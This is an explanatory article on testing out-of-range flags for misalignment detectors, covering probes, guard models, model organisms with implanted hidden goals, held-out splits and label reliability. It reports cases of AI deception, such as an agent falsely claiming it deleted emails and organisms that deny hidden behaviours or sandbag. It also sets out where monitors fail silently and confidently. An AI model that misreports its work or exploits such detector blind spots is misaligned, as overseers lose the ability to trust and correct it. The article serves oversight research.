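# Testing Out-of-Range Flags for Misalignment Detectors on Held-Out Model Organisms and Environments

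## What an out-of-range flag is and what a test of it must show

A misalignment detector is a program that scores what a language model reads, writes or computes internally for signs that the model is working against the people it serves, for example by lying about what it has done, sabotaging a task or hiding a goal. Developers want such detectors because nobody can read everything that a widely used model produces. A detector's accuracy is known only for the cases its builders tested. Its *validated range* is the set of models, behaviours, prompting styles and environments where they measured that accuracy and found it adequate. (An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and its environment is the set of tools, tasks and surroundings in which it works.) An *out-of-range flag* is a signal, separate from the detector's verdict, that a new case lies outside the validated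 range and that nobody should rely on the verdict.

The flag can also be wrong, so an operator has to test it before relying on it. The tester withholds whole groups of cases from everything used to build the detector and the flag, then measures whether the detector gets worse on those groups and whether the flag fires on them.

Current models misbehave in ways that a detector should catch. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday chores in simulated email, shopping and music apps, under pressure that made an honest report awkward. In one Gmail clean-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. An automated judge found misleading reports in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and none of Claude Opus 5's, excluding runs it could not decide.

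### Probes, guard models and model organisms

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each piece of text. The simplest version, a linear probe, averages the activations from one layer over the whole text into a single list *x*, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds the results up:

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

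Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The weights are learned from labelled examples. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system raises an alarm. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks. The target is misuse by a person rather than misalignment of the model, but the method is the same, and so is the weakness: probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

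A guard model is a language model that developers have trained further to label conversations as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard among recent examples. Such a model typically reads the conversation and outputs a one-word verdict, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" serves as the score. It needs only the text, so an operator can use it on a model whose activations they cannot access, but they must run a second language model to do so.

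Measuring either kind of detector requires examples of misalignment with trustworthy labels, and the label often can't be determined from a transcript alone. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two models deny having the same hidden goal. Only one of them is lying, and only a person who knows how each model was made can tell which.

Researchers therefore make *model organisms*, models trained or prompted to show a known misaligned behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 of them for *AuditBench* (2026), each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that it does not admit to when asked. The five organisms in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) misbehave only when their standing instructions suggest that oversight is low. One stops after completing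 roughly the first 25–60% of a numbered list of tasks. Each of these organisms has a control, a twin trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. The controls are important for testing because they supply harmless cases that resemble the misaligned ones in most other respects.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Suppose a detector scores nine conversations. It gives the four misaligned ones 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

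With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches three of the four misaligned conversations, so its *recall* is 75%. It also raises a false alarm on one of the five harmless conversations, so its *false positive rate* is 20%. With the threshold at 0.75, it raises no false alarms but catches only two misaligned conversations, so the false positive rate falls to zero and recall falls to 50%. The detector's *operating point* is its recall and false positive rate at the threshold in use.

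*AUROC* summarises the ranking without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random misaligned conversation scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, four misaligned and five harmless conversations make 20 pairs. If the misaligned conversation scores higher in 17 of them, the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

Now suppose we run the same detector in a new environment where every score is half as large. The highest score is now 0.45, so nothing crosses the threshold of 0.5 and recall is zero. An operator who watched only the AUROC would miss this, because the order of the scores has not changed and the AUROC is still 0.85.

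A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive runs at a strict threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to spot false claims in their agents' reports, and on runs by Gemini models the probe for outright falsehoods reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. These false positive rates count single turns of a conversation, while recall counts whole runs, so they understate how often the probe could flag an honest run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, and at 1% per turn an honest run of that length could have up to a 16% chance of at least one false alarm.

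Pooling different kinds of misbehaviour into one figure can also hide poor performance on one of them. The lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.98 on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers were spontaneous, and the rest came from prompts that instructed the model to lie. On the spontaneous lies, a paired version of the measure fell to 0.72 for one version of the detector and 0.53 for another. The detector's validated range therefore covers only instructed lying.

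### Wrong, with no sign of it in the score

On unfamiliar cases, a detector's score often does not move towards the middle of its range to indicate uncertainty, so a separate flag is needed.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark of misbehaviour absent from a detector's training data. It gives the example of a guard model trained on conversations in which an assistant calls functions, meaning it has other software carry out an action. In the training data, the calls always succeed and the label is always "safe". In a later conversation, a call returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that it has added "buy groceries" to the to-do list. The guard model labels this conversation "safe" too, because its training never rewarded it for comparing the assistant's claim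 with the call's result, and every function call it had seen was labelled "safe".

Training a classifier only requires it to find features that separate the training classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. Given an airplane, it may answer "cat" or "dog" with high confidence if the airplane shares whichever features separated the two animals. The classifier cannot output "neither", and training gave it no reason to represent what airplanes look like. Guard models use similar shortcuts. When Lek and colleagues revealed a prompt to four guard models a little at a time, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving the phrase could reverse it.

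The clearest evidence of how confident such mistakes can be comes from detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) examined three released detectors. It set each detector's threshold to give 1% false positives on a standard benchmark, then kept that threshold fixed while changing the kind of attack. The share of attacks that got through ranged from 1% to 97%. On the attacks they missed, the detectors' average confidence that the input was harmless stayed between 0.99 and 1.00. These are not misalignment detectors, and a probe on activations might behave differently. But the result means we can't assume in general that a classifier's score will show when the classifier is unreliable.

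Confident errors also limit a common remedy, which is to send a probe's uncertain cases to a second classifier. Kramár and colleagues trust their probe when its score is extreme and pass the cases with intermediate scores, about 8% of the total, to a full language model. The combination has a lower error rate than either classifier alone, but a case that the probe scores confidently and wrongly never reaches the language model.

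A probe that ranks familiar cases almost perfectly can fall below chance on unfamiliar ones, as *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes of earlier work on lie detection. An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmless cases tend to score higher than misaligned ones, so the detector directs reviewers to the wrong conversations.

### A second question and its four outcomes

Feng and colleagues distinguish two questions, "is this safe?" and "is this something I've seen before?" A guard model's score addresses the first and a flag addresses the second. A flag meant to protect a detector's users should meet a stricter standard and show whether a case is like those on which somebody checked the detector. This is because a detector may well have been trained on a kind of conversation for which nobody measured its accuracy.

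When the flag fires, the operator should not rely on a "safe" verdict from the detector. For a single case, the operator can hold back the response or the agent's next action, or send the conversation to a human reviewer or a detector that costs more to run. If the flag keeps firing on one kind of case, for example after the agent gets new tools, the operator should collect labelled cases from the new setting, measure the detector on them, and then either extend the validated range or retrain the detector.

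Whether any of this effort is worthwhile depends on what the detector's accuracy was doing at the time.

| | Flag stays quiet | Flag fires |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector's accuracy holds** | The operator relies on the verdict, rightly. | Needless warning: reviewers spend time on sound verdicts, and harmless work waits. |
| **Detector's accuracy falls** | Silent failure: the operator relies on a bad verdict, and misbehaviour goes through. | The operator distrusts the verdict, rightly. |

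A silent failure leaves the operator worse off than having no flag, because the lack of a warning gives them another reason to believe a wrong verdict. Each needless warning does less harm, but there can be many of them. A flag that fires on 1% of 100,000 daily conversations leaves 1,000 to review each day, and if nearly all turn out to be fine, reviewers will soon stop looking closely.

Feng and colleagues encountered both. In their account of the function-call example, the flag catches the lie that the guard model passed, but it helped much less in their measured results. On two sets of conversations in which an assistant deceives a user about function calls, the guard model alone caught 0.6% and 2.8%. When they added to its score a measure of how unfamiliar the activations were, it caught 2.7% and 8.5%, still missing more than nine in ten of these conversations.

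To test for the opposite error, they machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model raised no false alarms on them, but with the unfamiliarity measure added, the system flagged 98.4%. Those flags were needless if the guard model was still accurate in Swahili, which this test can't establish. All 500 conversations were harmless, so a guard model that passed everything in Swahili, including lies, would also have raised no false alarms. Someone would have to test it on misaligned conversations in Swahili to know whether it stayed accurate, and therefore which cell of the table the result belongs in.

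### Novelty and failure have to coincide

Most flags detect novelty, but the operator wants to know about failure, so these flags are useful only to the extent that novelty predicts failure. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) made this point about image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. A classifier can handle many unfamiliar images correctly, and a monitor that rejects them discards correct answers. It can also get familiar-looking images wrong, and a monitor that checks only for novelty misses those errors. They propose judging a monitor by the classifier errors it catches, a setting they call out-of-model-scope detection.

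A flag that reads the same internal features as the detector it monitors can also fail on the same inputs. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A flag that used the classifier's features to measure how far an image was from the familiar ones told dogs from those images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features hardly distinguished them.

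A flag could predict the detector's errors directly instead of measuring novelty. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tries this for security guardrails, using a second model to estimate the probability that the guardrail's verdict is correct. Error is the right thing to predict, but the second model also has a limited range. Across 13 held-out datasets, even the best-calibrated pairing of estimator and guardrail had an average gap of about 20 percentage points between estimated and actual accuracy. A flag that predicts error therefore still needs to be tested on unfamiliar cases.

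So the tester has to measure the link between the flag and detector failure on groups of cases, because the flag fires on single cases but accuracy can only be measured over many. For each held-out group, the tester needs the detector's recall and false positive rate at the threshold in use, and the share of cases on which the flag fires.

The choice of held-out groups can determine the test result in advance. Suppose the detector fails on three of six held-out groups and works on the other three. A flag that fires on every case in all six detects novelty perfectly, but it doesn't help the operator tell which groups the detector fails on. If the tester had held out only the three groups where the detector fails, the same flag would have looked flawless.

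## Stating the claimed range and deciding what to withhold

To stop the choice of groups from settling the result, the tester writes the claim down first. The claim lists the models, behaviours, prompting styles and environments in the validated range, and the departures from that range that should set off the flag. Suppose a company uses a guard model to check transcripts from its coding agents. Its claim might be:

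| | Inside the validated range | Departures that should set off the flag if accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Models built on base models A and B | Models built on any other base |
| **Behaviours** | False progress reports, deleted tests | Other deception or sabotage |
| **Prompting style** | Misbehaviour on instruction | Misbehaviour that nobody asked for |
| **Environments** | Web and database projects with the current tools | New tools, other kinds of project |

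(A base model is the general-purpose model that developers train further to make a specialised one.)

The company also has to list the combinations it measured. If it tested models built on A in web projects and models built on B in database projects, it has not measured models built on A in database projects. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, including attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools. On one collection of these hidden attacks that Fomin kept out of training, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9%, while a probe trained the same way on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

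### Fixing the pass mark

The claim also needs numbers. Suppose the guard model catches 85% of misaligned runs inside the range, at a 1% false positive rate. The company might count the guard model as failing on a group if its recall there is below 75% or its false positive rate is above 3%. The flag must then fire on at least 60% of cases in a failed group and at most 5% of cases in any other group. The company should also decide how many cases each group needs and how many groups the detector has to fail on, because if the detector does well on every group, the test shows only whether the flag avoids firing when the detector works.

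All of this has to come before the test because near misses are tempting to excuse. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used a written specification called an Operational Validity Contract, which required monitors to reach 80% recall at false alarm budgets of both 5% and 10%. A monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request reached 78.2% at the 10% budget, and Gao recorded a failure. For a test on agents under prompt injection, Gao had required at least 40 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The test produced only 38, so Gao reported that it had too little data and did not run more cases to reach 40.

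The same discipline can apply to the organisms. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes screening 13 AuditBench organisms under preregistered rules. To pass, an organism had to show its hidden behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of the ordinary Qwen3-14B model by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed.

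### Four kinds of held-out group

A held-out group can be a whole organism, behaviour type, prompting style or environment. Setting aside random cases is not enough, because the detector will have trained on others much like them. Fomin measured the difference on 18 public collections of malicious and harmless prompts. When test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, the Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin withheld whole collections, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. These probes detect attacks on a model rather than misalignment in it, but random splits hide the same weakness in any classifier that can learn patterns specific to its data sources.

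Withholding an organism simulates using the detector on a model it has never been tested on. This is simple for a guard model, which only reads transcripts. A probe's weights, however, fit only the model whose activations it was trained on. If the withheld organism has a different base model, the tester has to run the training transcripts through the organism and train a new probe, so the test evaluates the method for building probes rather than one set of weights. With either detector, someone deliberately gave the organism its misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's internal representations. Their organisms may therefore be easier to catch than a model whose misbehaviour emerged more diffusely in ordinary training.

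Withholding a behaviour type only partly imitates misbehaviour that the developers did not foresee, because the tester did foresee it. The test is also harder when the withheld behaviour is closer to those left in training. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, give an example from image classification. If a classifier has trained on cocker spaniels and labradors, a flag can easily mark birds as unfamiliar, but huskies are much harder, so a test with only birds overstates what the flag can do. They recommend withholding some classes from within each broader category. For a misalignment detector, this could mean withholding one kind of false report while training on the others. Conversely, if the familiar data leave out shih tzus by accident, the flag may fire on them even though the claimed range includes all dogs.

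Prompting style matters because many lie detectors are trained on models instructed to lie, while a deployed model that lies usually does so without instruction. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of lying in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and a user then asked about the fact. The instructed version also told the model to answer honestly or deceptively, while the spontaneous version only supplied a motive. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety log, and reporting an injury would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. A second language model then judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive.

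Luikham trained linear probes on each kind of lying and tested them on both. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on deceptive answers and its accuracy on honest ones, so guessing scores 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 100% |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 93.4% |
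| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 98.0% |

The result depends on which lies are withheld. A tester who trained on spontaneous lies and withheld instructed ones would see little sign of a problem. The reverse test, training on instructed lies and withholding spontaneous ones, is the one that matters for deployment. Its recall was between 79% and 87% over three runs, with false positive rates of 2% to 5%. Performance fell more on harder tasks. Luikham also trained a probe to sort instructed answers into fabrications, omissions and honest answers, which it did perfectly. On spontaneous answers, it recognised only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, while guessing would get 33% of each.

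The size of the loss differs between studies. On spontaneous lies, Luikham's best transferred probe still had an AUROC of 0.918, while the lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* did much worse. The lies Luikham tested were not entirely spontaneous, because GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios and put the temptation in the prompt. This differs from a model lying over many steps to serve a goal it acquired in training. Luikham studied a single model and did not test a flag, so a tester can use the result to choose which style to withhold, but not to predict whether any flag would fire on it.

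Withholding an environment from training simulates giving an agent new tools or moving it into another company's systems. The environment's tools, kinds of task and standing instructions should all be absent from training, because a new mailbox with the same tool descriptions and instructions is hardly a new environment. Even a very different test environment has invented users and no real consequences, and a model that recognises it as a test may behave better there than in real use.

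### The nested split

Building a detector and a flag involves many choices, such as which layer to read, how to measure unfamiliarity and where to put the threshold. The tester has to make these choices without help from the groups that will judge the result. This takes two loops and a final test:

1. Set aside a sealed final set of whole groups, which nobody uses until the last step.
2. In the outer loop, remove one of the remaining groups from detector training, flag fitting and threshold setting.
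3. In the inner loop, withhold each of the groups still left in turn. Build every candidate version of the detector and flag on the rest, score it on the group withheld, and keep the settings that do best on average.
4. With those settings, rebuild the detector and flag on all the groups left after step 2. Set the thresholds on cases from these groups and freeze everything.
5. Test on the group removed in step 2 and on fresh cases from the familiar groups. Then put the removed group back and repeat from step 2 with the next one.
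6. After every group has had its turn, run the inner loop once more on all the unsealed groups, build the final version, and test it once on the sealed set.

When the groups are organisms, the outer loop is called leave-one-organism-out testing. The fresh familiar cases in step 5 show whether the flag stays off when it should. For this reason, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues split familiar classes so that each makes up the same share of the training and test data, but put each unfamiliar class entirely in one or the other.

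The inner loop is necessary because familiar cases often don't show which choice is best. Probes trained on instructed lies scored 100% on other instructed lies at all five layers that Luikham tried, so those scores give no reason to prefer one layer. On spontaneous lies, the version that transferred best was trained on activations at the end of the prompt and then applied to the answer. It scored 50% at layers 20 and 25, 64% at layer 30, 87% at layer 35 and 85% at layer 40. Luikham's main results are for layer 35, where the probes did best, so the 89.3% in the table is partly a result of choosing the layer using the test data. With an inner loop, Luikham would have chosen the layer using another withheld style, such as lies told in role-play, and kept the spontaneous lies for the test.

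Tuning on the outer groups spoils the test because, with enough attempts, a useless flag will pass by luck. A useless flag with an even chance of being right about each of six outer groups has a 1/64 chance, or 1.6%, of being right about all six. If the tester tries 20 unrelated settings, all equally useless, and reports the best one, the chance that it is right about all six is 1 − (63/64)²⁰, or 27%.

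Published studies often take some of these precautions and miss others. Feng and colleagues used only familiar data to set the weight of their unfamiliarity measure, but they compared six ways of reading the activations on the same seven held-out test sets. The one they adopted reached an average recall of 44.8%, while the other five reached between 39.3% and 40.6%, little better than the 38.8% of the guard model alone. It was also slightly the best on familiar misbehaviour, so they might have picked it without seeing the held-out results, but nobody knows how much of the gain would remain on an eighth set. Fomin chose the layers for three of the four models by their scores on withheld collections, so the true fall in accuracy may be larger than the published one. Sheshadri and colleagues reserved 12 of their organisms, covering six behaviours, for developing auditing tools, but their reported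 results include those six behaviours as well as the other eight.

A sealed set can be used only once. If the flag fails on it and the team revises the flag, the new version needs a new sealed set, because the team now knows what went wrong on the old one. Gao followed this rule in the prompt-injection test. Development data had already suggested that activations added nothing to what a text-based monitor could predict, but Gao still ran the planned monitors once on the test data and kept failed runs in the record without generating replacements.

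The same logic applies to any held-out group that later enters training. Adding the groups where a detector failed is usually right for the product, but those groups can then no longer test how it handles unfamiliar cases. When Feng and colleagues added just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defined what was familiar, the share of such conversations that their system flagged fell from nearly all to 7.6%. They can no longer use Swahili to test how the system treats a language it has not met. Training on a related group can also make a held-out group a weaker test. Their guard model missed nearly all the conversations in which an assistant lied about missing or failed tools, but it caught 28.4% of them after they added a different set to its training, in which the assistant hides tool calls it has made.

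### Leaks between groups

A leak is anything that a held-out group shares with the training data but that a new case in deployment would not. It makes the held-out group easier than new cases in deployment.

| What the groups share | How it distorts the test | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | The withheld organism's activations and phrasing resemble those in training. | Record every organism's base. Repeat the test with all organisms on that base removed. |
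| **Training recipe** | The detector picks up traces of how the organism was made. | Score a well-behaved control made by the same recipe. A high score points to a leak. |
| **Prompt template** | Stock wording marks the misaligned cases. | Search for duplicates and near-duplicates. Reword the template and score again. |
| **Data generator** | One model's writing style marks the misaligned cases. | Train a classifier to name the generator. Regenerate some cases with another model. |
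| **Judge** | The detector copies the judge's mistakes, and the test counts them as correct. | Relabel a sample by hand or with a different judge. |

Duplicates are the easiest leak to find, and official splits can contain them. In the data for the refusal monitor, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set. Removing them lowered recall at the 10% budget only slightly, from 78.2% to 77.4%. Feng and colleagues looked for subtler overlap by asking a judge model whether any training conversation had the property that was supposed to be new in each test set.

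Shared style is harder to judge. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from using the monitored model's activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Breaking the activations down into more detailed features raised this to 96.6%. Several of the collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. This does not prove that the probe does so. When Fomin deleted 14 features identified as such shortcuts, the AUROC on withheld collections changed by only 0.1 points. A source classifier can therefore show that a leak is possible, but measuring how much it affects the probe's performance requires withholding the source.

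Luikham labelled 120 answers by hand to check the judge model's labels. The two sets of labels agreed on whether an answer was a fabrication in 85% of cases and on whether it was an omission in 82%. The judge had sometimes treated fabrication and omission as mutually exclusive. If the same judge labels both the training data and the held-out group, a detector that learns to treat them that way will be marked correct for it in the test.

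The training recipe can matter a great deal even when the behaviours and the base model stay the same. In AuditBench, an automated investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest kind of organism and 22.2% on the hardest. The two kinds differ in how Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviour and trained the organism not to confess. They warn that tools that look good on one recipe can fail on harder targets. This warning also applies to detectors, although they score transcripts while the investigator questions a model.

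Organisms that share something the deployed case will lack should be withheld from training together. Whether a shared base model is a reason to group them depends on the claim. If the company claims only that its detector works on models built on base A, that base is part of the range. If it claims that the flag will fire on other bases, every organism built on A has to be withheld together when A is used as the test.

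Some groups are obviously related. Fomin merged two collections of password-stealing prompts because both used the same system prompt. In less obvious cases, the tester can withhold a group alone, then withhold it together with the groups it may be related to, and see whether the result changes. For two collections of plainly harmful requests, accuracy was 71.1% when Fomin withheld them one at a time and 44.6% when Fomin withheld them together. For three collections of attacks hidden in emails, documents and tool outputs, accuracy changed little, from 62.3% to 61.6%.

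Category names are a poor guide to how closely the categories are related. When Feng and colleagues trained their guard model on the other set of lies about tools, its recall on hidden tool calls rose to 12.3%, but training it on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, raised that recall to 20.8%.

### Eight organisms, three base models, two recipes

Suppose a tester has eight organisms for testing a guard model and its flag. The organisms come from three base models and two training recipes, one using example conversations and the other using documents that describe the behaviour.

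| | Base A | Base B | Base C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversations** | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 7 |
| **Documents** | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Leave-one-organism-out testing gives eight results. But when organism 1 is held out, the training set still includes organism 2, which has the same base model and recipe. These results can support only the narrow claim that the flag works on another organism made much like the existing ones.

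To support a claim about new base models, the tester has to hold out all the organisms on one base together, which gives three results instead of eight. Holding out recipes the same way, to support a claim about new recipes, gives two results, one of them from a detector trained on only organisms 3, 6 and 8. If the deployed model may differ in both base and recipe, testing organism 8 means removing everything on base C and everything made from documents, which leaves 1, 2, 4 and 5 for training. The tester can do this for each of the six cells in the table, but the six results reuse the same three bases and two recipes, so they are not independent and the effective sample size is less than six. If one language model wrote the training data for all eight organisms, no split can test how the detector handles organisms trained on data from a different model.

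The nested split also uses up groups. It needs at least four, one each for the sealed set, the outer loop, the inner loop and training. A tester with only three base models can drop the sealed set, or can drop the inner loop and fix every setting in advance, perhaps by copying a published design. Dropping the inner loop is usually safer, because an inner loop that trains on a single base model is a poor guide to which settings will carry over.

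A ninth organism built on base A from conversations would add cases but no new group. Building it with a fourth base model, a third recipe and a different data generator would add a new group for each.

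## Choosing model organisms whose labels can be trusted

An extra organism improves the test only if its labels are right. Suppose a lie detector catches 85% of lies inside its validated range, and the tester counts it as failing on any group where recall drops below 75%. A held-out organism supplies 200 answers labeled "lie", but in 40 of them the model was mistaken, not lying. If the detector works as well as ever, it catches 136 of the 160 real lies and classifies almost none of the 40 mistakes as lies, so its measured recall is about 68%. The out-of-range flag correctly does not fire, but the tester records a silent failure because measured recall is below 75%.

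Wrong labels can also hide a real failure. An organism labelled as lying may produce its false statements by rote, and the detector may have learned to recognise rote statements from similar organisms. Recall then looks high, and the tester counts the out-of-range flag as correct for staying off, even though nobody has tested the detector on a deliberate lie.

How much evidence a label needs depends on what the detector is meant to catch. A tester can check whether an agent deleted tests by looking at the files, but labeling a statement as a lie requires evidence of what the model believed. In February 2026, about 25 researchers met to agree on standards for deception detection. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they were almost unanimous that anyone proposing a detector must explain how they know whether a model is lying.

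### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples they need to evaluate such detectors. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. In the paper's usage, a system believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer predicts what it does.

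Much deceptive behaviour is a learned reflex rather than a strategic attempt to change what someone believes. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play, may be manipulating its owner's beliefs or may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether it stops when its owner is plainly sceptical. The same doubt applies to a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It is probably carrying out a trained response without trying to make Alice believe anything. Reflexes and strategic lies may have little in common inside the model, so a detector that caught every strategic lie might miss every reflex. A tester who used reflexes as the held-out group would then measure a drop in accuracy that has no bearing on strategic lies.

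A model labeled as deceptive may also have only been playing a role. Models have rarely deceived anyone in their usual role as an assistant, so researchers often write fictional scenarios that invite deception. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most probably write such prompts, it very often named AI safety researchers, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. The question may have made that answer more likely, so this does not prove that the model treated the scene as fiction when it replied to the President.

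A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often use one conversation to establish a model's belief, add pressure in another, and label any contradiction a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and Gemini maintained this when questioned. After the MASK scenarios, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. Restoring Gemini's identity after the Qwen prompt took convincing counter-evidence or something close to a jailbreak, unless the prompt had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. The prompt without "pretend" seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer that the usual method would label a lie.

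These problems affect a large share of real labels. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) report that about a quarter of their labels changed when a judge model reviewed them. Labeling responses by the instruction the model was given is no safer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to tell deceptive instructions from honest ones did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers.

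### Ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds, and none of them removes the need to show what the model believed.

Many researchers now aim to detect any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive, which is a simpler target. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for the belief. The conversation may contain the fact, for instance in the result of a tool call. The model may state the fact reliably once the tester removes the pressure to say otherwise. The developers may have trained the model on data it could hardly have learned without absorbing the fact. A fact in the conversation is the safest evidence, because the label then hardly depends on which model is speaking. Removing pressure means changing the prompt, which may change the belief. Training may teach a model to give the right outputs without the belief behind them.

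Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. Smith and colleagues considered this method sound for 2025 models, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. But a lie gets the label "honest" if the model doesn't write down its intention to deceive. A detector tested on these labels might also be responding to the written intention, in which case it would fail on a model that left its intentions out of its written reasoning.

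Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so a tester who fine-tunes an organism to hold a known belief still has to check that it holds that belief. This is harder once the organism has learned to deny it. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect the model's behavior beyond the denial, such as a belief about the user's gender that shapes the model's advice.

When testers study agents doing real tasks, they can compare what the agents do with what they say, but there are also more innocent explanations for a false report. The remaining option is to build detectors on simple lies and hope they generalise to strategic ones. They may, but nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic lies.

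Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require labelling individual statements. Two equally capable players play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player wins more than half the time, the detector is useful. A tester could repeat this across several games and check whether the flag fires in those where the detector gives no advantage. The tester would need to choose the games carefully, because a player's role often predicts whether they will lie, and a detector could help its player win just by recognising the role.

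### What existing organisms establish

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms with publicly available weights and, for most of them, found little evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says.

| Family | Trained behaviour | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Password Lock** | Imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | The makers checked only behaviour |
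| **Sandbagging Auditing Games** | The same, with other odd behaviours as distractions | The makers checked only behaviour, and doubt that the organisms think of themselves as underperforming |
| **AuditBench** | One of 14 hidden behaviours, which it denies | The makers checked only behaviour |
| **Taboo** | Hints at a secret word but never says it | The word is absent from training, but the organism may have learned only the hints |
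| **Secret Side Constraint** | Follows an encoded instruction and denies that it can decode it | The decoded text is absent from training, but the organism may have learned only the response |
| **Soft-Trigger** | Does worse on a quiz when the prompt contains certain kinds of phrase | The test phrases are absent from training, but the organism may react to their topic |
| **Gender Secret** | Assumes the user's gender and denies it | Answers fit the assumed gender on new questions that do not ask about it |

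These organisms are still useful. Cooney and colleagues accept behaviour alone as evidence when a detector is one of several auditing tools used to help catch bad conduct. They want evidence of belief when someone will use the detector to claim, for example, that a model almost certainly has no hidden goal. The screening that admitted seven of 13 AuditBench organisms measured how often each behaviour appeared, so it supports testing whether a detector catches the behaviour, but not whether it catches lies.

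The base model can also make the labels unreliable. Many of these organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, it falsely confessed on four, including to having a hidden objective. They asked the same questions of an organism that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the models that grade its answers. It denied this training but said it had a secret objective to take over the world. When a model describes itself this unreliably, its denial of a hidden goal may reflect confusion rather than deception.

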